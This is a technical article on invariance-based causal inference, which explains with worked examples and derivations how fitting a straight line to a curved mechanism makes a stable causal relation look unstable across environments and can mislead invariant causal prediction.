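# How model misspecification makes a stable causal relation look unstable under covariate shift

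## Environments, stable causes and models that are too simple

Invariance-based learning is a branch of statistics and machine learning that uses differences between datasets to decide which relations to trust. An analyst collects data on the same variables from several sources, such as hospitals, countries or periods, and keeps only the relations between inputs and outcome that are the same in all of them. The reasoning is that a cause acts the same way everywhere, while a coincidental association depends on local circumstances. But the analyst compares fitted models, not the causal relations themselves. A model that is too simple for the true relation, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, can differ between two hospitals merely because their patients differ.

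### Patients from several hospitals

Suppose several hospitals record who smokes and who has lung cancer. The share of smokers may vary a good deal between hospitals, but the effect of smoking on the lungs should not. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to motivate its method. Each hospital is an environment, meaning one source or condition of data collection with its own joint distribution of the inputs X and the outcome Y. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) mentions other examples, such as ten countries or consecutive blocks of time in an economic series. Researchers don't have to know what makes the environments differ. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) allows for unknown and poorly controlled interventions, as long as each data point is labeled with its environment.

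Smoking is a causal feature here because it helps cause the outcome, Y. A spurious feature predicts Y without causing it, and its relation to Y can change between environments.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Indiana. A separate network could identify which system an image came from, with over 99.9% accuracy for Mount Sinai and the NIH. The image features that identify the hospital do not cause pneumonia, but they predict it very well in the pooled data. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH images together (AUC is the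 chance that a random sick patient ranks above a random healthy one). The pneumonia network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Zech and colleagues could not rule out other reasons for the drop. But when they built training sets with equal pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH, performance held up in Indiana. When they made the rates differ tenfold, performance improved on images from the two training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana.

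Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give an artificial example with the arithmetic in full view. One input, X₁, causes Y, and Y in turn causes the other input, X₂:

$$Y = X_1 + \text{noise}, \qquad X_2 = Y + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose X₁ is a cause of Y and X₂ is an effect of Y. In one environment X₁ and the noise in Y each have variance 10, and in the other each has variance 20. The noise in X₂ has variance 1 in both. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ gives a slope of 1 in both environments, but regressing Y on X₂ gives 0.952 in the first and 0.976 in the second. This slope changes only because Y has become more variable; the equation that produces X₂ is identical in the two environments. When Y is regressed on both inputs, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are about 0.09 and 0.91 in the first environment, and about 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. So the regression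 with the lowest error relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, X₂. If something in a new environment sets X₂ to a million regardless of Y, any predictor with weight on X₂ fails badly, while the one that uses X₁ alone works as well as before.

### Why a cause should act in the same way everywhere

A structural equation says how a variable arises from its direct causes. For the outcome it reads

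$$Y = f(X_C, \varepsilon),$$

where X_C stands for the direct causes of Y and ε for noise that is independent of them. This rule is the causal mechanism, and m(x) is the mean outcome it gives at causal inputs x. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, put the intuition in physical terms: a mechanism is a property of the world and does not depend on what one feeds into it.

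If f and the distribution of ε are the same in every environment, then the distribution of Y given X_C is also the same, because it depends on nothing else. The proof is trivial, as Bühlmann says. The substantive assumption is that no environment acts on Y directly or changes its equation, although the causes may shift in any way.

The idea comes from econometrics. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, traces it to a 1943 paper by Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist who read each equation of an economic model as a hypothetical experiment. To predict the effect of a policy, Haavelmo changed the equation that the policy alters and kept the others the same. In his example, a government adjusts its spending to hold national income at a chosen level, while consumption and private investment still follow their old equations. Economists came to call equations that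 stay the same under such changes "autonomous". "Modular" and "invariant" are later terms for much the same property.

For decades, researchers used known causes to infer which relations would be stable. Peters and colleagues did the reverse, using stability in the data as evidence about which inputs are causes. This is harder because the true causes are rarely the only stable set. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that the relation stays invariant when any variables that are not downstream of Y are added to the direct causes. The direct causes are the smallest invariant set, but only if the environments differ in enough of the right ways.

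The assumption has limits unrelated to the choice of model. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) adopts the philosopher James Woodward's point that a mechanism is stable under some changes but not others. For example, a person's cognitive mechanism may stay the same on a given day as the visual input varies, which is a fairly modest claim. *Causal Inference* (2025) warns that autonomy does not always hold in real systems, since an intervention can also change how people report the outcome.

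A missing cause is perhaps the most common problem. Suppose the hospitals record smoking but not exposure to asbestos, and in one port city the smokers are mostly shipyard workers. Smokers there have more lung cancer than smokers elsewhere, although the biology is the same. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) explains that the distribution of Y given the observed causes is an average over the unobserved ones, with weights that can differ between environments. A richer model of the recorded inputs would not help, because the distribution of Y given those inputs really has changed. Misspecification is a separate problem that arises even when the data contain every direct cause.

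### What can change between environments

Wong and colleagues write the joint distribution in environment e as a product, for the case in which the spurious features X_S arise from the outcome:

$$p_e(x_C, x_S, y) = p_e(x_C)\; p(y \mid x_C)\; p_e(x_S \mid y).$$

The subscript e marks the factors that may vary between environments. A change in p(x_C) is a change in the distribution of the causal inputs, as when one hospital sees more smokers. A change in p(x_S | y) alters the link between the outcome and a spurious feature. For example, one hospital might use a portable scanner only for its sickest patients, while another uses one for everybody. The middle factor is the causal mechanism, which has no subscript because the theory assumes it does not vary. If it did vary, perhaps because cigarettes in one region were less harmful, the difference reported by an invariance method would be real.

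Covariate shift usually means that the distribution of all the inputs changes while the distribution of the outcome Y given those inputs does not, and concept shift means that the distribution of Y given the inputs changes. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the terms this way. But when the inputs include a spurious feature, a change in its link to Y also changes the distribution of Y given all the inputs, so it counts as concept shift even though the mechanism that produces Y has not changed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues therefore assume covariate shift only for a subset of the inputs, and the direct causes are the natural candidate. In this narrower sense, covariate shift is a change in p(x_C) with p(y | x_C) fixed.

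Real datasets mix all of this together. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) predict circulatory and kidney failure from the records of 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases on three continents. The mix of patients shifts between databases, since one comes from a children's hospital and another covers only patients with a suspected infection. Prescribing habits differ too. Vasopressors should raise blood pressure in any hospital, but their use is also associated with higher mortality because doctors give them to severely ill patients, and that association can change with treatment policy. The diagnosis of circulatory failure depends on blood-pressure readings, which are very sparse in the children's and infection databases, so even the recorded outcome may not mean quite the same thing in all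 nine.

An invariance method should detect a change in a spurious relation without being affected by a shift in the causal inputs. Whether it can distinguish the two depends on the model it fits.

### The best predictor in a limited class

The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its expected loss there. With squared error this is

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big].$$

A learning method does not search through all conceivable functions. It chooses from a predictor class F, for example all straight lines, and the best-in-class predictor for environment e is the member of F with the lowest risk in that environment:

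$$f_e = \arg\min_{f \in F} R^e(f).$$

Among all functions of the causal inputs, m has the lowest squared-error risk in every environment, because the conditional mean minimizes expected squared error. If F contains m, the best predictor in F is therefore m in every environment where the inputs vary enough to determine the function. The model is misspecified when F does not contain m. The best predictor in F is then a compromise that fits m most closely where the environment has most of its cases, so it can change when the distribution of inputs changes.

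In a made-up example, 1% of non-smokers and 10% of smokers have lung cancer at each of two hospitals, but 20% of patients smoke at the first hospital and 40% at the second. If the model class contains only constants, so that every patient gets the same prediction, the best constant is 2.8% at the first hospital and 4.6% at the second. If we change only the model class, so that it allows separate predictions for smokers and non-smokers, the best predictions are 1% for non-smokers and 10% for smokers at both hospitals.

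Whether the distribution of Y given its causes is invariant depends only on the world, but whether the best-in-class predictor is invariant also depends on the model class. Apparent non-invariance occurs when the mechanism is the same across environments but the best-in-class predictor or its errors differ.

Statisticians reached this distinction for reasons unrelated to causal discovery. In *Models as Approximations II*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2016) call a fitted quantity well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the inputs, and they stress that this is a "joint property" of the quantity and of the distribution of Y given the inputs. The slopes of a least-squares line are well-specified exactly when the true mean is linear. The fitting procedure matters as well as the model class. Ridge regression, which shrinks the slopes by penalizing their size, generally gives slopes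 that depend on the input distribution even if the true mean is linear. Buja and colleagues regard misspecification as normal in real data, so some dependence of this kind is to be expected.

Conversely, the best predictor can be stable when the full distribution of Y given its cause is not. In the example from Arjovsky and colleagues, the slope on X₁ is 1 in both environments, but the variance of the noise in Y doubles from one to the other.

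Work on invariance often assumes both that the distribution of Y given some subset of inputs is invariant and that the relation is linear. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues state these as separate assumptions. Peters and colleagues state their principle for a general function, then work mostly with linear models for simplicity. If the mechanism is stable and linear, regressing Y on its direct causes with unlimited data gives the same coefficients in every environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models* (2017) points out that when relations are nonlinear, the true causes may not give an invariant linear model, and the method can then lose its statistical guarantee.

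### What three methods compare

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), the method of Peters and colleagues, regresses Y on each candidate set of inputs and tests whether the coefficients and the distribution of the residuals (actual minus predicted outcomes) differ between environments. It accepts the sets for which the test finds no difference, and returns the inputs that all the accepted sets share.

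Invariant risk minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation (a set of features computed from the inputs) on which the same predictor is optimal in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the final predictor and uses a gradient penalty to measure how far it is from optimal in each environment.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* introduced variance risk extrapolation (V-REx), which compares only the risks, one number per environment. V-REx penalizes the variance of these risks and so favours predictors whose errors are about equally large in every environment.

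## A straight line fitted to a curved relation

ICP, IRM and V-REx all judge a relation by way of fitted predictors, so it matters what a best-in-class predictor depends on. With squared error a few lines of algebra settle this. Take a predictor f that uses only the causal inputs, and add and subtract m(X) inside its risk:

$$R^e(f) = \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_e\big[(m(X) - f(X))^2\big].$$

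The cross term drops out because the noise, Y − m(X), averages zero at every value of X. The first term on the right is the variance of the noise, which no choice of f can reduce. The best-in-class predictor therefore minimizes the second term, which for inputs with density p_e is

$$\int (m(x) - f(x))^2\, p_e(x)\, dx.$$

Geometrically, f_e is the projection of m onto the predictor class F, meaning the member of F closest to m. Closeness depends on the environment, because the squared gap between the predictor and m at each x is weighted by the share of the environment's cases at x.

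The size and shape of the noise do not affect the best line. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) state a lemma in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that least-squares coefficients depend on the data distribution only through the mean response and the distribution of the inputs. So if two environments share the same m but have different best lines, the difference must come from their input distributions.

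### One curve and three lines

Suppose that in every environment X causes Y according to

$$Y = X + 0.5X^2 + \varepsilon,$$

where the noise ε is independent of X and has mean zero and variance 0.5. X is normally distributed with variance 0.5 everywhere, but its mean μ is 0 in the first environment, 1 in the second and 2 in the third. One could think of X as outdoor temperature on some convenient scale and Y as electricity use, in three cities with the same buildings and habits but different climates.

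The predictor class contains only straight lines. The best line has slope b = Cov(X, m(X)) / Var(X), and its intercept makes it pass through the point of means. For a normal variable with variance σ², the covariance of X and X² is 2μσ², so

$$b = \frac{\sigma^2 + 0.5 \cdot 2\mu\sigma^2}{\sigma^2} = 1 + \mu.$$

The mean of Y is μ + 0.5(μ² + σ²). Subtracting bμ leaves an intercept of 0.5σ² − 0.5μ², or 0.25 − 0.5μ² here.

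| Mean of X | Best slope | Best intercept | Risk of the best line | Risk of the first environment's line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.625 | 1.375 |
| 2 | 3 | −1.75 | 0.625 | 6.625 |

Each line predicts equally well in the environment it was fitted to. The curve minus the local best line is 0.5(x − μ)² − 0.25 in all three environments, so the line is too high near the mean and too low at both ends. This gap adds 0.125 to the noise variance of 0.5. The lines do much worse in other environments. In the third environment, for example, the first environment's line has more than ten times the risk of the local line.

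At current temperatures, an extra degree raises electricity use three times as much on average in the hottest city as in the coolest, because the curve is steeper where the hottest city's days lie. An analyst who saw only the slopes would be wrong to infer that the cities respond to temperature by different rules. If the coolest city had the hottest city's weather, it would have the same fitted line as the hottest city. A fourth city with a mean temperature of −1 would have a slope of zero, and the analyst might mistakenly conclude that temperature has no effect there.

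### The slope as an average of local slopes

The derivative of m is 1 + x, and its average over an environment with mean μ is 1 + μ, which is also the slope of the best line. This holds for any smooth curve (under mild conditions on its growth) as long as X is normal. The normal density p satisfies (x − μ)p(x) = −σ²p′(x), so integration by parts gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X, m(X)) = \int (x-\mu)\,m(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\sigma^2 \int m(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[m'(X)].$$

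Dividing by the variance leaves b = E[m′(X)]. The identity is known as Stein's lemma, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) credits its use in regression to Brillinger (1983) and Stoker (1986). *Review of ensemble gradients for robust optimisation* (2023) notes that the regression estimates the average gradient, not the gradient at a point. In the example, the average gradient equals the gradient at the mean because m′ is a straight line. With m(x) = x³ and inputs centred on zero, the gradient at the mean is zero, but the best line has slope 3σ².

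Real inputs are seldom normal. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2024), in *Dynamic Causal Effects in a Nonlinear World*, give the general version, which goes back to earlier work by Yitzhaki. The slope is still a weighted average of m′, now with weights

$$\omega(x) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{1}\{X \ge x\},\, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}.$$

These weights are never negative, integrate to one, and depend only on the distribution of X. They are largest at the mean of X and decrease on either side. This limits the distortion, because if m increases everywhere, the fitted slope is positive in every environment, however much its size varies. The slope in the fourth city could be zero only because m has a negative slope to the left of −1.

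The shape of the input distribution matters as well as its mean and variance. For the curve in the example, skew in the input adds κ/(2σ²) to the slope, where κ is the third central moment. Suppose the second environment had an exponential distribution, shifted and scaled to keep the mean at 1 and the variance at 0.5. The best slope would then be about 2.71 instead of 2. Comparing the means and variances of the inputs would not reveal this change.

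Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller estimated the weights for four published series of surprise changes in government spending. The weights were roughly symmetric for the two series that measure general spending. They were heavily skewed towards large increases for the two that measure news about future defence spending, because both contain an extreme value in the third quarter of 1950, just after the Korean War began. Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller conclude that slopes from the defence series mostly describe sharp military build-ups. If the economy responds differently to large increases than to cuts, the two kinds of series can give different slopes for that reason alone.

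### When the slopes depend on the inputs

Buja and colleagues prove that the least-squares coefficients depend on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the mean response is a nonlinear function of the inputs. "Depend" here means that at least two data distributions with the same mean function have different coefficients.

If m is linear, the best line is m itself. If m is curved, the proof places all the inputs on just enough points to determine a linear function, which means two points when there is one input variable. The best line then passes through the curve at both points. With the curve from the example, inputs at 0 and 1 give a line of slope 1.5, and inputs at 1 and 2 give a line of slope 2.5. Any curve that is not straight has two such pairs of points with different lines through them.

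Berk, Buja and colleagues (2018), in *Assumption Lean Regression*, describe how an analyst might misread such a difference. Suppose income depends on education through the same curve for men and women, but the two groups have different distributions of education. Straight lines fitted to each group will have different slopes. The analyst may add an interaction between gender and education and report that education affects income differently for women, when the groups differ only in how much education they have. Berk and colleagues apply the same point to randomized trials of an education subsidy in two places. Even if randomization removes confounding and each trial estimates its local effect correctly, the effects can differ because people in the two places start with different levels of schooling.

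The definition of a well-specified quantity in *Models as Approximations II* extends this theorem to other kinds of fit. In symbols, Buja and colleagues call a quantity θ, such as a slope or an average, well-specified for a given distribution of Y given X if

$$\theta(P_{Y|X} \otimes P_X) = \theta(P_{Y|X} \otimes P'_X)$$

for all acceptable input distributions P_X and P′_X, where the symbol ⊗ combines the two parts into a joint distribution. "Acceptable" excludes cases in which the data do not determine θ. An environment where X never varies, for instance, is compatible with infinitely many lines.

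They also give a test that one can apply on paper. Many fitted quantities solve an equation of the form E[ψ(θ; Y, X)] = 0, and they are well-specified exactly when the same value of θ solves the equation conditional on each x. For least squares, this requires the line to equal m(x) at every x. Minimizing absolute errors instead requires the conditional median of Y to be linear in x. If the skewness of the noise varies with x, the mean may be linear in x while the median is not, so the choice of loss can determine whether the same data show apparent non-invariance.

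Another of their cases is relevant to methods that compare risks. The average variance of Y given X is well-specified only if the variance is the same at every value of X. If outcomes are noisier at high values of X, an environment with higher values of X has a higher risk, even for a predictor that equals m exactly.

A larger predictor class removes the problem only if it contains m. Adding a squared term would fix the running example, where m is quadratic. For other curves, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller show that when X is standard normal, the derivative of the quadratic fit at x is E[m′(X)] + x·E[m″(X)]. Both averages depend on the distribution of X. The fitted derivative can even be negative at large x when m increases everywhere, whereas the slope of a straight-line fit would still be positive.

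### White's results

Much of this goes back to the econometrician Halbert White. Buja and colleagues cite his *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions* (1980) for the dependence of the slopes on the inputs. In *Nonlinear Regression on Cross-Section Data* (1980), White argued that analysts of stratified surveys should treat the inputs as independent draws from distributions that need not be identical, rather than as fixed, which was the usual practice. This is close to the setting of several environments. Müller summarizes two later results in *Weighted least squares estimators in possibly misspecified nonlinear regression*. White showed in 1981 that least squares under a wrong model still converges to the parameter with the smallest mean squared prediction error. In 1982 he showed that maximum likelihood converges to the member of the model closest to the true distribution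 in Kullback–Leibler distance, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Collecting more data therefore makes the estimates of the slopes of 1, 2 and 3 more precise without making them converge to a common value.

White's "sandwich" formula for standard errors also matters for any test that compares slopes. When the model is misspecified, the fitted line varies from sample to sample even if there is no noise in Y, because each sample has different inputs and so covers a slightly different part of the curve. The usual formula treats the misfit as noise unrelated to X, while the sandwich formula remains valid in large samples. In the example, with 1,000 cases in an environment, the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.035 for the slope, but the correct value is about 0.047.

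The sandwich standard error can be larger or smaller than the usual one. Buja and colleagues regressed counts of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract features. The sandwich standard error was 84% larger than the usual one for the share of industrial property and 42% smaller for median income. Correcting the standard errors makes a comparison between environments more reliable, but it does not make the slopes equal. In the example, the slopes of neighbouring environments would still differ by about 15 standard errors.

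### Shifts that do no harm

Shifts in the causal inputs are harmless when F contains m. If F does not contain m, the theorem guarantees only that some pair of input distributions gives different fitted lines, so a particular shift may still be harmless.

The condition is easy to state. Let the old line leave a gap g(x) = m(x) − f_e(x). The same line is still the best one in a new environment e′ if

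$$\mathbb{E}_{e'}[g(X)] = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{e'}[X\,g(X)] = 0,$$

so that the gap still averages zero and has no linear trend under the new inputs. In the first environment of the example, g(x) is 0.5x² − 0.25. Any symmetric distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.5 meets both conditions, whether or not it is normal. An extreme case puts half the inputs at about −0.71 and half at about 0.71. The best line again has slope 1 and intercept 0.25, but now it passes through the curve at both points, so its risk falls from 0.625 to 0.5. A shift can thus leave the predictor unchanged and still alter its errors.

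Other shifts change only the slope or only the intercept. Doubling the variance of X from 0.5 to 1, with the mean held at 0, keeps the slope at 1 but raises the intercept from 0.25 to 0.5 and the risk from 0.625 to 1. For the cubic m(x) = x³, the slope under normal inputs is 3(μ² + σ²). Changing the variance therefore changes the slope, while moving the mean from −1 to 1 keeps the slope the same and changes the intercept from 2 to −2. Whether a shift is harmless thus depends on the curve, which the analyst doesn't know.

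Such shifts are also harder to see when there are several inputs. Let Y be the product X₁X₂ plus noise, where both inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear predictor is a constant equal to the correlation between X₁ and X₂. Two environments can have the same distribution of X₁ and the same distribution of X₂ but different best linear predictors, because the inputs are correlated in only one of them. Buja and colleagues warn that such differences can be virtually impossible to diagnose when studies report only summaries of each input separately.

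### Curvature and shift together

Replace the coefficient 0.5 in the example with a general c, so that m(x) = x + cx². The best slope becomes 1 + 2cμ, and two environments with means μ₁ and μ₂ have slopes that differ by

$$b_2 - b_1 = 2c\,(\mu_2 - \mu_1).$$

The second derivative of the curve is 2c, so the difference in slopes is the curvature times the shift. If either factor is zero, the slopes agree. A nearly straight relation compared across very different environments can produce as large a difference as a strongly curved one compared across similar environments. For other smooth curves and normal inputs with a common variance, the difference is, to a first approximation, the average of m″ times the shift.

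The spread of the inputs within each environment strongly affects how easy the curve is to notice, although it does not appear in this formula. Buja and colleagues point out that a linear model is more likely to look correct over a narrow range. Suppose the variance of X in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.5. The three slopes would still be 1, 2 and 3, but the misfit would add only 0.00125 to a noise variance of 0.5, and a plot of the residuals in any one environment would look like noise. With 1,000 cases per environment, the estimated coefficient on a squared term would typically be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero, too close for a conventional test to detect the curve reliably. The slopes of neighbouring environments, however, would differ by about 7 standard errors. An analyst who checked the linear model separately in each environment would probably find nothing wrong with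 it, and would then see what looked like overwhelming evidence that the relation had changed.

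## A linear causal test that rejects the cause and accepts an effect

For the three cities, invariant causal prediction (ICP) formally tests whether slopes of 1, 2 and 3 could come from a single equation. Its guarantee against false claims holds only if the true causes pass such tests, and here the true cause fails. ICP then usually returns no causes, which is harmless, but it can also return an effect of Y as a cause.

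### Testing every set of inputs

For each set S of inputs, Peters and colleagues test the hypothesis that a single linear equation holds in every environment:

$$Y = a + X_S\gamma + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \text{ independent of } X_S,$$

with the same intercept a, the same coefficients γ and the same noise distribution throughout. The empty set is a candidate too. It passes if Y itself appears to have the same distribution everywhere.

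Their two tests check a slightly weaker hypothesis, that the coefficients and the residual variance are the same across environments. The coefficient test leaves out one environment at a time, fits a regression to the others, and uses it to predict the outcomes in the one left out. If one equation holds everywhere, the mean squared prediction error should be about as large as the residual variance in the other environments. A 1960 result by the economist Gregory Chow shows how far the ratio of these two quantities can differ from one by chance when the noise is normal.

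The residual test is faster. It fits one regression to the pooled data and compares the residuals in each environment with those in all the others, using a t-test for the means and an F-test for the variances. *Invariant Causal Prediction* (Meinshausen, 2019), the manual for the accompanying software, lists a test of this kind as the default.

ICP returns the inputs that all the passing sets share. In one application, Peters and colleagues asked which of about a dozen attributes of 4,739 American pupils influence whether they complete a bachelor's degree. The two environments were pupils who lived near a four-year college and pupils who lived farther away. Of 8,192 possible sets, 1,565 passed. ICP also gives each input a confidence interval that covers the estimates from every passing set, so an input missing from even one of them gets an interval that includes zero. Only the intervals for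 the pupil's test score and for having a father without a college degree excluded zero.

### The guarantee and what it rests on

Let S* be the set of true causes and Ŝ the output. If each test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α, then

$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

Ŝ is the intersection of all the sets that pass, so if S* passes, Ŝ cannot contain anything outside S*. S* passes with probability at least 1 − α, because the hypothesis is true for S*.

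ICP needs no correction for the number of sets it tests, which may run to thousands. Mey and Castro (2024) point out in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models* that only the test of the true set has to be valid, because accepting a wrong set can only shorten the list of causes that ICP reports. In simulations of 100 linear scenarios, Peters and colleagues found that ICP kept the rate of false claims at or below the intended 5%, while every other method they tried had rates of 40% or more in some scenarios.

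All of this depends on the hypothesis being true for S*. If a curved mechanism makes it false, the test will almost certainly reject S* given enough data, and the output will then depend on which other sets pass.

Researchers still use the linear version in settings where this could matter. *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations* (2026) estimates correlations from language models' answers about patient populations with different means, then tests whether the regression slopes agree. In the paper's account, the slopes should stay the same if the inputs include the direct causes and the mechanism is stable, but that follows only if the mechanism is also linear.

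### Adding an effect of Y

In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen construct a case, their Example 3, in which the output includes an effect of Y. It uses the same curve as the electricity example. The cause, previously X, is now X₁, and there is a second input:

$$Y = X_1 + 0.5X_1^2 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = 0.5X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + \eta.$$

The noise terms ε and η are independent and normal, each with variance 0.5. X₁ again has variance 0.5 and mean 0, 1 or 2, depending on the environment. X₂ is an effect of both X₁ and Y. If Y is a city's electricity use, X₂ might be the temperature of the city's transformers, which depends on their load and the weather.

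Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$X_2 = X_1^2 + \varepsilon + \eta.$$

X₂ is therefore a noisy measurement of the squared term that a straight line in X₁ cannot express. Half of X₂ contains exactly the 0.5X₁² in the equation for Y, so

$$Y = X_1 + 0.5X_2 + R, \qquad R = 0.5(\varepsilon - \eta).$$

The remainder R has variance 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.25. Its covariance with ε + η, the noise in X₂, is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. Since R and ε + η are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent. R is also independent of X₁, and therefore of both inputs. None of this depends on the mean of X₁, so the same linear equation holds exactly in all three environments, as ICP's hypothesis requires.

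With unlimited data, the four candidate sets give the following regressions.

| Inputs used | Mean of X₁ is 0 | Mean of X₁ is 1 | Mean of X₁ is 2 | Residual variances | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | average of Y: 0.25 | average of Y: 1.75 | average of Y: 4.25 | 1.125, 2.625, 5.125 | fails |
| X₁ | slope 1 | slope 2 | slope 3 | 0.625 in each | fails |
| X₂ | slope 0.50 | slope 0.79 | slope 0.71 | 0.75, 0.46, 0.33 | fails |
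| X₁ and X₂ | slopes 1 and 0.5 | slopes 1 and 0.5 | slopes 1 and 0.5 | 0.25 in each | passes |

Only {X₁, X₂} passes, so ICP returns both inputs as causes. At the 5% level, this set passes in at least 95% of samples, and in large samples the other three sets almost never pass. ICP is designed to make a false claim at most 5% of the time, but here it makes one at least 95% of the time. More data narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. With 1,000 cases per environment, the interval for the effect of X₂ runs from about 0.49 to 0.51, although the true effect is zero.

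The accepted equation predicts very well as long as X₂ arises in the usual way. If a fault in the coolest city raises the transformer temperature, X₂, to 10 whatever the load, electricity use does not change and still averages 0.25. The accepted equation now predicts an average of 5, and its mean squared error rises from 0.25 to about 23. The line fitted to that city on X₁ alone still has an error of 0.625. ICP rejected that line because it does not hold in the other cities, but it is much safer than the accepted equation if something interferes with X₂.

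### A change that the residual test misses

When the three environments contribute equal shares of the data, the coefficient test and the residual test both reject {X₁}. The pooled line has slope 2, and its residuals average 0.17, −0.33 and 0.17 in the three environments.

If the third environment is dropped, the tests disagree. The pooled line for means 0 and 1 has slope 1.5, and its residuals are

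$$0.5(X_1 - 0.5)^2 - 0.375 + \varepsilon.$$

X₁ − 0.5 is normal with mean −0.5 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, with the same variance. Its square therefore has the same distribution in both, and so do the residuals. No test that compares only the residual distributions can find a difference, however much data there is. The coefficient test finds one easily, because each environment's line, when applied to the other environment, has 2.2 times the risk of that environment's own line, and the threshold for 1,000 cases per environment is about 1.13.

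Meinshausen's manual also describes an option that checks whether the residuals are correlated with the inputs within each environment. This check would reveal the problem, because the correlation between the residuals and X₁ is about −0.41 in the first environment and 0.41 in the second.

The coefficient test is more sensitive than the residual test, but it gives a worse answer here. Under the residual test, {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} pass while {X₂} and the empty set fail, so ICP correctly returns X₁ alone. Under the coefficient test, {X₁} fails and ICP's output includes X₂.

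### When every set fails

Peters and colleagues foresaw that the set of true causes might fail the test because of a nonlinear relation or a hidden variable. Their main defence is that the other sets will often fail too. ICP then returns the empty set, which tells analysts nothing about the causes but trivially satisfies the guarantee, since it contains no false causes.

This works for the original electricity example. Without X₂, the only candidates are {X₁} and the empty set, and both fail. It also works for a more ordinary effect of Y. Suppose X₂ is Y plus independent noise of variance 0.5. In the regression on both inputs, the slope on X₁ is then 0.44, 0.89 and 1.33 in the three environments, so {X₁, X₂} fails. The other three sets also fail, so the output is empty.

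A wrong set can also pass without naming an effect. In Example 2 of *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, X₁ influences Y only through X₂ and X₃:

$$X_2 = \sqrt{3X_1 + \eta_2}, \qquad X_3 = \sqrt{2X_1 + \eta_3}, \qquad Y = X_2^2 - X_3^2 + \eta_Y.$$

A linear regression of Y on its direct causes, X₂ and X₃, is not invariant. The squares undo the square roots, so Y equals X₁ plus noise that does not depend on the environment. {X₁} therefore passes the invariance test, and ICP reports an indirect cause instead of the direct ones. Strictly speaking, this breaks ICP's guarantee, but changing X₁ would change Y, and Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest that the failure is not too severe.

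Peters and colleagues prove a proposition that seems to limit this kind of error. They show that if a passing set contains inputs that are not direct or indirect causes of Y, removing one of them that has no influence on any other member of the set leaves a smaller set that is still invariant. Repeating this step eventually leaves only direct and indirect causes, so the intersection of the passing sets cannot contain an effect of Y. The proof assumes that no independence in the data results from an exact cancellation.

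However, the proposition concerns invariance of the full distribution of Y given the inputs, not the linear hypothesis. In Example 3, the distribution of Y given X₁ and X₂ depends only on how Y arises from X₁ and how X₂ arises from both. Neither changes between the environments, so {X₁, X₂} is truly invariant and the linear test correctly accepts it. Removing X₂, as in the proof, leaves {X₁}, which is also invariant. A perfect test would accept both sets, and ICP would return X₁. The linear test's only mistake is rejecting {X₁}, and accepting that set would have kept X₂ out of the output.

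As a further safeguard, Peters and colleagues make no prediction unless at least one set fits reasonably well, with a p-value above 0.1. They applied this rule to yeast data, with 160 samples of normal strains as one environment and samples of strains with a deleted gene as the other. The residual test produced eight predictions that could be checked against held-out deletions. Six were correct, while random guesses would have been right about 9% of the time. When the cutoff was lowered to 0.01, only 9 of 21 predictions were correct, a decline they had expected if some models were misspecified. The coefficient test did not show this decline, with 3 of 4 correct at 0.1 and 6 of 7 at 0.01. These counts are small, and nobody knows which errors came from curvature. The rule would offer little protection in Example 3, because {X₁, X₂} satisfies the linear hypothesis exactly and its p-value exceeds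 0.1 about 90% of the time.

Oates, Kasza and Mukherjee (2016), in *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen*, called the method's conservative behaviour "very appealing" because causal claims are hard to check against the data at hand. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (2024) reports that the linear test sometimes found the causes in nonlinear simulations, but recommends a nonlinear test where computing time allows.

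### How finely tuned the example is

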